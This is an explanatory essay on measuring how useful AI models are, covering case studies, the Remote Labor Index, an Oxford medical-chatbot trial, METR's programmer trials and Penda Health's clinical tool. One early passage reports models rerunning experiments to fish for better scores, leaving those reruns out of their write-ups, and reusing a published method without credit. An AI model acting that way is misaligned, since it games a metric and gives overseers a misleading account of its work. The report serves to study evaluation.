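Case studies do not show how often a scientist who tries the same thing will succeed. Suppose 500 scientists each bring a model four problems, and it makes real progress on 1% of them. The developer can publish 20 impressive cases. If ten scientists bring four problems each and the model makes real progress on half, the developer can also publish 20. Even if every account is accurate and describes the wrong turns, a reader can't tell these situations apart unless the developer also publishes how many problems people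 tried.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose the problem first and reported what happened. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with the improvement that human researchers had achieved using a method published too recently for either model to have seen.

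Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol left its own out.

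The write-ups alone would have suggested two successes. Owen and Bye could correct that impression because they had kept the full transcripts. They also found that newer models showed signs of having memorised the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging its source. A case based on unpublished human work stops being a test of discovery once that work is in the training data, so examiners need to replace such cases regularly.

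This was still only one hard research problem, so it provides little evidence about how often models help scientists with smaller steps, such as finding a relevant theorem, where a person chooses the problem and checks the answer.

### The Remote Labor Index

If a few cases are too few, researchers can collect hundreds and grade them all the same way. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, does this with 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

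When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only the 218 projects evaluators had graded when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

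Unlike eleven tasks at one employer, 240 projects are enough to estimate how often a model succeeds and to compare two models. If the projects are a fair sample of such work, 38 successes imply a true success rate between roughly 12% and 21%. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is also unlikely to be due to chance.

All-or-nothing scoring also gives a very different impression from Epoch's rubric, since it would have given every model in Epoch's autumn rounds a zero. A client who wants finished work needs to know what share of projects were acceptable, while an editor who plans to repair a draft may learn more from the rubric.

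The growth from 2.5% to 15.8% is real progress, but it reflects stronger set-ups as well as better models. The newer models had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. This is a fair way to find out what each model can do, but to learn how much the models themselves had improved, the team would have to run an old one in the new set-up.

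Scale also makes human judgement expensive. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its evaluators and tuned it to match their average verdict on four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough to track relative progress. But it would have badly misled a company deciding how much work to hand over to the models, probably because the judge can't operate professional software well enough to inspect the files. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model behind it was crude and malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. The tuning probably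 contributed too, since almost all the examples used to tune the judge were failures, and later models' failures look more professional.

A large collection loses detail as well. Ho could explain why each output was useless to him, but a success rate over 240 projects gives a particular firm little idea of which ones it could delegate. Project length doesn't help it choose either, because in the index's data, success did not become rarer as projects took professionals longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Ho's forecast for the web interface assumed that longer tasks are harder, which may be true for coding but isn't across this wider range of work.

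### How much a few cases can support

Critics of case studies object that a handful of tasks, picked by the people who do them, can't support general claims. They are right about claims of how often a model succeeds. Epoch's 11 tasks were not a random sample of its work, and even if they had been, a model capable of 24% of that work would still have had a 5% chance of failing them all.

Adding more cases doesn't automatically solve this, because the choice of work matters as much as the amount. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first among recent models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, whereas Epoch put it 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology, and it deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Both rankings can be correct,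 and an employer should give more weight to the one based on tasks more like its own work.

Other claims are only about what can happen, and these need few cases. One invented footnote is enough to show that nobody should let that agent publish unsupervised, as one experiment in which a model mistakes its own error for a discovery is enough to show that somebody has to check its reports. These conclusions hold however the researchers chose the tasks, provided that they describe the set-up honestly.

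Ho would like economists, lawyers, mathematicians and others to each try three tasks from their own jobs in the same way. If 100 people did, their 300 cases would be equivalent to about 190 independent ones after the earlier correction for repeated uses by one person, assuming a correlation of 0.3. That would be far more than any single workplace could supply. Participants would have to register their tasks before starting, because people with a striking result are more likely to write it up.

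## Running a controlled study of people using the model

Epoch's staff could judge a model's work because they knew what good work looked like, but most users don't. The pharmacy chain's chatbot may be able to warn that ibuprofen is risky with blood thinners, but a customer still has to mention the blood thinner, notice the warning and act on it. A controlled user study measures whether people do all three.

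### Three sets of answers

The most informative design gives the same tasks to the model alone, to people using the model, and to people using whatever they would normally use. Suppose the pharmacy tests whether each can spot a dangerous combination of medicines, and finds that the model alone succeeds 90% of the time, customers with the chatbot 60%, and customers with leaflets and a search engine 50%.

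- The 30 points between the model alone and customers using it measure what goes missing between the two. Teaching the model more pharmacology would hardly help, since it already knows most of the answers.
- The 10 points between customers with and without the chatbot measure what it does for them, which is what the chain needs to know before releasing it.
- The 40 points between the model alone and customers without it are the benefit that someone might expect from test scores. In this example, that is four times the real benefit.

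The score for the model alone depends on how testers ask the questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people discuss 396 questions from MMLU, a common multiple-choice benchmark, with one of two models. When the models alone had to reply with a single letter, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 percentage points on average. When the models could answer in free text, as they would in a chat, the difference fell to 10 points, so about half of the apparent gap came from the test format.

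GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points on its own, but by less than 10 points when people used the models. People sometimes caught mistakes in a model's reasoning, and the weaker model made more of them. People's questions were also vaguer than the benchmark's. Anyone choosing between the two models by benchmark score would have overestimated how much the stronger one helps.

### Setting up the study

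*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an experiment led from Oxford, shows the whole procedure. In it, 1,298 UK adults acted out everyday medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use any source, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

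Three doctors revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that would fit each one. The scenarios were new, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Each included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which information mattered.

The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and gave each group a demographic mix similar to the UK's. Random assignment also tends to balance differences that nobody measures, such as how calmly people read medical text. That balance can be lost if more people leave one group than another. After assignment, 101 people dropped out, between 20 and 30 from each group, so there was no sign that frustration with the chatbots made people leave.

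Bean and colleagues preregistered their design and analysis, so they could not easily report only the comparisons that came out well. They planned to collect exactly two responses from each of 300 people per group. But two of the models stopped responding and 98 participants needed replacing, so they instead collected 600 responses per group, with at most two from any person, and disclosed the change. They added the tests of the models alone after preregistration.

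A controlled study should keep the model unchanged and limit the control group's exposure to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises fixing the model version, because an update halfway through would give early and late participants different products. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now show AI-generated text and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours.

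*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) blocked language models on the control group's laptops and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally. Blocking makes sense when a study is meant to measure what AI adds compared with having no AI. The pharmacy's customers already have other chatbots, so its control group should be free to use them.

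The course of action is easy to score because each scenario has one right answer out of five. For the conditions, Bean's team counted an answer as correct if at least one named condition was on the doctors' list, and did not penalise wrong guesses. Software matched the answers to the list, allowing for misspellings, and the team checked its results against 200 answers scored by hand.

### What happened with the ten scenarios

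The models could produce far more correct information than their users ended up with. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage and how often each model alone chose the right course of action.

| Model | Condition: model alone | Condition: mentioned in the chat | Condition: person's final answer | Course of action: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% | 64.7% |
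| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% | 55.5% |

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If 33% of the chatbot users succeeded, for example, about 46% of the control group would have.

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Choosing the right action matters more for safety than identifying the illness, since a person can call an ambulance without knowing what the illness is.

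The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users in identifying conditions. A model that lists six possibilities has six chances to match the doctors' list, while participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Scores for the course of action don't have this problem, because each answer had to be a single option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, so the gap was about 12 points, compared with 60 for conditions. Comparing chatbot users with the control group is fairer on both outcomes, because people gave all the answers.

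### Where the right answers went

With GPT-4o, 29 points of the drop came before the model had mentioned any relevant condition. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out information needed to identify the condition, and nine of those 16 people never mentioned any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

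The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the person supplied more details. Another two focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same chat.

Two people given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints one person's message, which described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. The other person described the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended emergency care. Bean's team treat this as inconsistency, though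 the sudden onset is an important clue. A doctor would have asked about it, and GPT-4o could have too.

At least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. Of the people whose chat with GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half named one in their final answer. They were not entirely at fault, because the models' suggestions were often wrong. Across the three models, a chat contained 2.21 suggested conditions on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One user trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident".

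These two losses need different remedies. A model can recover missing information by asking questions. It could help people choose by offering fewer possibilities, explaining which is most urgent and ending with a clear next step. Thirty transcripts are enough to suggest such changes but not to measure how common each fault is. If 16 in 30 chats begin with too little information, the true share could be between about 36% and 70%.

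### Exam questions and simulated patients

The team then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were poor predictors of how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains why this can happen. Exam questions start from a complete description of the case, so they don't test whether a person can work out what to tell the model.

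The weak relationship between exam scores and users' scores must be partly due to noise, because the team had only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. Noise is less likely to explain the gap between the scores, because for naming conditions, the exam score was higher than the users' score in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

Simulated patients did not match the real participants, though they had looked more promising because they hold a conversation. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the three models in 300 chats. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course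 of action or none did.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than another at choosing the course of action, people did about 3 points better. Simulated and human performance at naming conditions showed no relationship. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough, and a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

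Studies outside medicine found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on tasks from a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely became frustrated or vague, and made the AI agents look more successful than they were with people. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. The simulations were least realistic for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer relying on them would know least about how those customers fare.

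Training a simulator on data from real people can improve it. When Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data, the correlation between its results and people's results on new questions rose by more than 20 percentage points. But this requires running a study with people first, and people may treat the next model differently. Replayed real conversations begin with a person's own words, though they can't show what that person would do with the new answer.

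### How many people the study needs

A study with too few people will often miss a real effect. Suppose 45% of the pharmacy's customers find the right answer without the chatbot, and the chain wants to know if the chatbot lowers this to 35%. The number of independent responses needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the usual 5% level. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.45 and 0.35, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373 responses per group.

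Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of responses needed per group. A stricter significance threshold also raises that number. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would require about 633 responses per group.

Giving each person two scenarios reduces the number of people the pharmacy must recruit, but not by half, because someone who is good at describing symptoms will probably do well on both. The earlier correction for repeated uses multiplies the required number of responses by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's two responses. If ρ is 0.3, the pharmacy needs 485 responses from 243 people in each group, rather than 373 responses from 187 people. Recruiting 243 people is still easier than recruiting 373 for one response each.

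Bean's main tests treated the 600 responses in each group as independent, although the control group contained only 301 people. This makes the results look more precise than they are. In the worst case, where each person's responses are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.76 would widen from 1.45–2.13 to about 1.34–2.31, and the control group would still have a clear advantage.

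Researchers can also check whether repeated responses affect the results by analysing only the first one from each person. Tan, Thompson and colleagues did this in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) because some participants came back for several chats. Neither method helps with the small number of scenarios. Another thousand participants would make the results for Bean's ten scenarios more precise, but wouldn't show what happens in other scenarios.

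Studies are even harder when few participants succeed. In the laboratory trial by Hong and Kleinman's team, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete a set of biology procedures. Only four of the 77 with access to language models and five of the 76 without it finished the core sequence. The results were compatible with effects ranging from a 75% drop in the success rate to more than a doubling. Detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would have taken about 350 people per group. The team also recorded intermediate steps, which suggested that people with the models got somewhat further.

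*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should not aim for statistical power at all, and should instead describe in detail how people's behaviour changes. Detailed description is good for finding faults in a product, which is why Bean's transcripts were useful. But transcripts alone, however many, could not have shown that people did worse with the chatbots than without them.

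### Objections to the Oxford study

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, so they had none of the fear or pain that might make a real patient describe symptoms more or less carefully. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without rereading the scenario, but the scenario lists facts that a real patient might never think to mention. Acting could therefore make the missing information look more or less serious than it is. Since the control group was acting too, this should affect the comparison between groups less than the success rates.

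A developer can also use the method before trials in working clinics, because nobody goes without treatment if the untested model gives bad advice.

Another objection is that the control group could search the web, which is a strong alternative to a chatbot. This is a reason to trust the study's practical conclusion, because people who don't ask a chatbot will usually look somewhere else. However, the study can't show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. A few control participants may also have used AI, but this would have made the groups more alike, so it can't explain why the control group did better.

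The age of the models is a more serious problem. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. Payne, a family doctor, concluded in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready" to take on the role of the physician. Results from three 2024 models can't support such a general claim about AI in late 2026. But these models could already identify the relevant conditions when given the full scenario, so greater medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. It matters more whether newer models are better at talking to people.

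### What has changed with newer models

Models that interview the user seem to recover much of the missing information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one, meaning that the diagnosis was more often among their top five. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed standard medical questions or chose its own.

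This supports the Oxford team's explanation and shows that people don't give incomplete information just because they are acting. But Breda's team scored the chatbot's diagnosis, not what the person decided to do, so their result doesn't measure the points lost between the conversation and the final answer. They also had no group without AI.

Tan's study, also from Google, comes closer to measuring a benefit for users. The participants were 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a plain chatbot, and others used an agent built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and instructed to gather background, explain what to expect and suggest questions. Afterwards, 73.8% of the agent's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the plain chatbot's. A benchmark score for the model alone could not have shown this difference.

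The two groups may no longer have been fully comparable by the time of the analysis. The team randomly assigned 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started. After exclusions, such as chats that weren't about health, the analysis kept 50% of those who had started with the agent and 42% of those with the plain chatbot, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. Feeling prepared also doesn't guarantee a better appointment. Clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive, but their ratings did not correlate significantly with participants' ratings, so a developer needs both. NIST's testers and annotators similarly disagreed about spoilers.

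People who know what to ask can benefit greatly from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. By the formula above, 16 independent responses per group would be enough to detect an effect this large, so the small sample is no reason to dismiss the result. The trial does not show that patients would benefit in the same way.

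Training isn't always necessary. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems and models from 2025. These novices were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices benefited greatly but often fell well short of what the models could do. Hong and Kleinman's trial used models from the same period and found no significant benefit when novices did physical tasks. Results from written problems therefore need checking before anyone applies them to physical tasks.

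Newer products still misjudge how urgently people need care. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, an evaluation of ChatGPT Health found that it directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. When friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

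The control group has changed as well. In 2024 the Oxford team could treat a web search as a non-AI resource. By 2026, as Tan's team report, one in four American adults used AI for health advice, so "usual resources" often include a chatbot. A new model now has to improve on the AI that people already use. That improvement will usually be smaller, so detecting it will take more participants.

None of these studies repeats Bean's three-way comparison with one of the best models of late 2026. A developer could do so without a large budget, since Bean's team paid its 1,298 participants only about £2,900 in total. The team has published its scenarios, data and code, but new models may have seen those scenarios in training, so the larger expense would be paying doctors to write new ones.

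## Running a field trial in real work

In a field trial, people use the model for work they would be doing anyway, and its output affects them or the people they serve. Little depended on the answers in the Oxford study or NIST's field testing, because the Oxford volunteers acted out illnesses and NIST's testers did assigned tasks.

Suppose the pharmacy chain lets its pharmacists use a model to draft letters to doctors about dangerous combinations of medicines. In a controlled study, each pharmacist would get a complete file and a quiet room. In a shop, the telephone rings, the file lacks last week's prescription, and a pharmacist with a long queue may be tempted to sign a draft without reading it closely. A field trial measures the combined effect of the model and these conditions, which is what the chain needs to know. It is worse than a controlled study at showing which part caused a bad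 result, and that result may reach a patient.

Some field trials test a product before launch, while others study tools already on sale. Trials of tools on sale come too late to inform the release of those tools, but they can show developers of later tools what to measure.

### Choosing what to randomise and what to measure

The chain needs a fair comparison between work done with the model and without it. It can randomise at three levels:

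| Randomise by | At the pharmacy | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | A coin flip for each letter decides whether the pharmacist may use the model | Each pharmacist works both ways, so fast and slow workers don't distort the comparison | Pharmacists may hold back letters they don't want to write alone |
| Person | Half the pharmacists get the model | Nobody has to switch back and forth | Colleagues share tips and patients |
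| Site | Half the shops get the model | A whole team can change its routine | There are few shops, and their customers differ |

The choice of what to randomise greatly affects how much the trial can detect. Suppose 40 pharmacists in ten shops write 200 letters each, or 8,000 in total. If the chain randomises by letter, most differences between pharmacists cancel out and nearly all the letters count. If it randomises by pharmacist, the earlier correction for repeated uses applies. With a correlation of 0.05 between letters by the same pharmacist, the 8,000 are worth about 730 independent ones. If it randomises by shop, even a correlation of 0.02 between letters from the same shop reduces them to about 470.

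The main outcome should not depend on how people feel about the tool. The chain could measure the time until a letter passes the usual check, or the number of serious errors. Counting output is riskier. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that earlier trials counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code and people may split their work into smaller pieces.

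The chain should also decide before the trial starts when to pause it. Suppose pharmacists normally make a serious error in one letter in 200, or about two in 400 letters. If the chain paused at six serious errors in 400 letters, it would have only about a 2% chance of pausing the trial of a tool that left the error rate unchanged, and about an 81% chance if the tool quadrupled the rate. The chain should also pause the trial if even one letter recommends a lethal dose.

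Stopping early because the results look good requires a stricter rule. If the chain tests for a benefit every week at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has about a 19% chance of appearing to work at some point in ten weeks.

The trial affects both pharmacists and patients, so the chain needs consent from both. Pharmacists should be able to refuse without their manager holding it against them. Someone qualified should check every letter before it goes out, at least at first.

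### Programmers who felt faster

Between February and June 2025, the evaluator METR ran a field trial of AI programming tools that were already on sale. Most participants used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers who contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomised by task:

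1. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip allowed or forbade AI for each job.
3. The programmer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project's normal review.
4. The programmer reported the time spent, including any changes the reviewer asked for.

The programmers defined the jobs before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting jobs up afterwards. The projects' reviewers also had high standards, which made it harder to save time by submitting sloppy work.

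The measure of the effect was the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus one. A result of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Over 246 jobs, averaging two hours each, the result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
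| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. An AI developer that surveyed them would have concluded that its tool saved a fifth of their time. The programmers were experienced and were judging their own work, so asking better-informed testers would not have solved the problem.

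METR also measured the slowdown using times the programmers reported, so the measurement is not completely independent of their impressions. But they reported each job's time separately, and a bias in favour of AI would have hidden a slowdown rather than created one.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result, including the size of the projects and the programmers' experience with the tools (only 44% had used Cursor before). They found evidence that five factors contributed and evidence that six did not, and the other nine remained uncertain.

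With 16 people and an interval that almost reaches zero, the trial doesn't establish how large the slowdown was. The participants also knew their code unusually well, so help may be worth less to them. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would slow down the same people. The trial tested tools from early 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. The gap between what people felt and what METR measured is a more lasting reason not to replace a trial with a survey.

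### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools that, like those in the first, were already on sale. METR (2026) reported the results in February, covering 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects.

Returning programmers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR calls these changes "speedups" and writes them as −18% and −4%. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped.

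The change since the first trial is somewhat stronger evidence. If the two trials were independent, the difference between +19% and −18% would be about 2.3 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, more than chance would usually produce. But only ten of the original 16 programmers returned, and they may not have been typical of the 16.

METR considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

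An invented example shows how this hides a benefit. A programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, so it would cut the total from 20 hours to 15.7, a saving of about 21%. If the programmer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the trial measures a saving of only 5%. Adding more programmers who do the same would narrow the margin of error around that 5% but wouldn't correct it.

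Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, work without AI looks quicker than it should. Programmers who ran AI agents in the background also found it hard to report their time, because they worked on something else while they waited. Counting the waiting time makes AI look slow, but leaving it out may make it look too fast.

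METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. This makes it harder to tell how much of the refusal came from better tools. METR thinks enthusiasm for AI was the main cause.

It concludes that the estimates probably understate the benefit, and that programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The direction is plausible because refusals and withheld tasks both hide gains, but the size is unknown. Some participants report very large savings, but in the first trial such reports were far from the measured times.

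METR proposes six ways to continue the research, and each gives something up:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, should make people more willing to follow the rules, but they allow less time to see how working habits change.
- Fixed tasks stop people from choosing what to submit, at the cost of some realism.
- Randomising by person stops them from holding back tasks that they'd hate to do unaided. But keen users may refuse to join if they could spend the whole trial without AI, and the trial detects less.
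- Records of real use cover many more people, but those who use AI heavily may differ from those who don't.
- Careful questionnaires, combined with studies of how people spend their time, are cheap but still depend partly on impressions.
- Tests of what agents can do by themselves avoid the problem of recruiting people, and therefore can't measure how people work with them.

A developer preparing a release can run a simpler trial by randomly assigning people to the new model or the one they already use, so nobody has to give up AI. This shows whether the new model improves on the old one, but it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI, which is what METR wants to know. People may still hold back tasks if they know the new model is much better, so the developer should hide which model each person has where possible.

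### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, ran a field trial of AI Consult before giving it to all its clinicians. The tool checks a clinician's notes for possible mistakes during a patient's visit. It was a new product built on a model already on sale, OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

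In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda therefore rebuilt it to run automatically. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow bell signals advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, though the clinician still makes every decision.

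From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, with 57 clinicians in the group with the tool and 49 in the group without. For clinicians without the tool, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", storing its advice without showing it, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received.

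Penda used the first month for training and repairs. Its staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that the advice often arrived too late because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Testing before the rollout had missed this. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when a warning about the prescription was of little use, so Penda coached them to write notes during the visit. A benchmark of GPT-4o's medical knowledge would not have revealed either problem.

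At the start, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, even though only one group could see the alerts. Penda then recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

To measure the quality of care, 108 doctors reviewed records from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The main analysis covered visits from March onwards:

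| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

This means about seven fewer visits with a treatment error in every 100. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, with an interval that included zero. The later result therefore reflects the combined effect of AI Consult, the faster software and the coaching, and another clinic that only installed the tool might gain less.

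The doctors who reviewed the visits saw only the written records. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. This could partly explain why errors in history-taking fell most, but it explains less convincingly why the reviewers also found fewer inappropriate prescriptions. Pairs of reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Because they didn't know which group the visit came from, their disagreement is more likely to have made a real difference look smaller than to have created a false one.

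Only 36 of the 57 clinicians in the AI group answered a survey, but all of them said the tool had improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

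### The later trial and its patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, run from April to July 2025, with patients' health as the main outcome. AI Consult was already in use by then, so this was not a pre-release test. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

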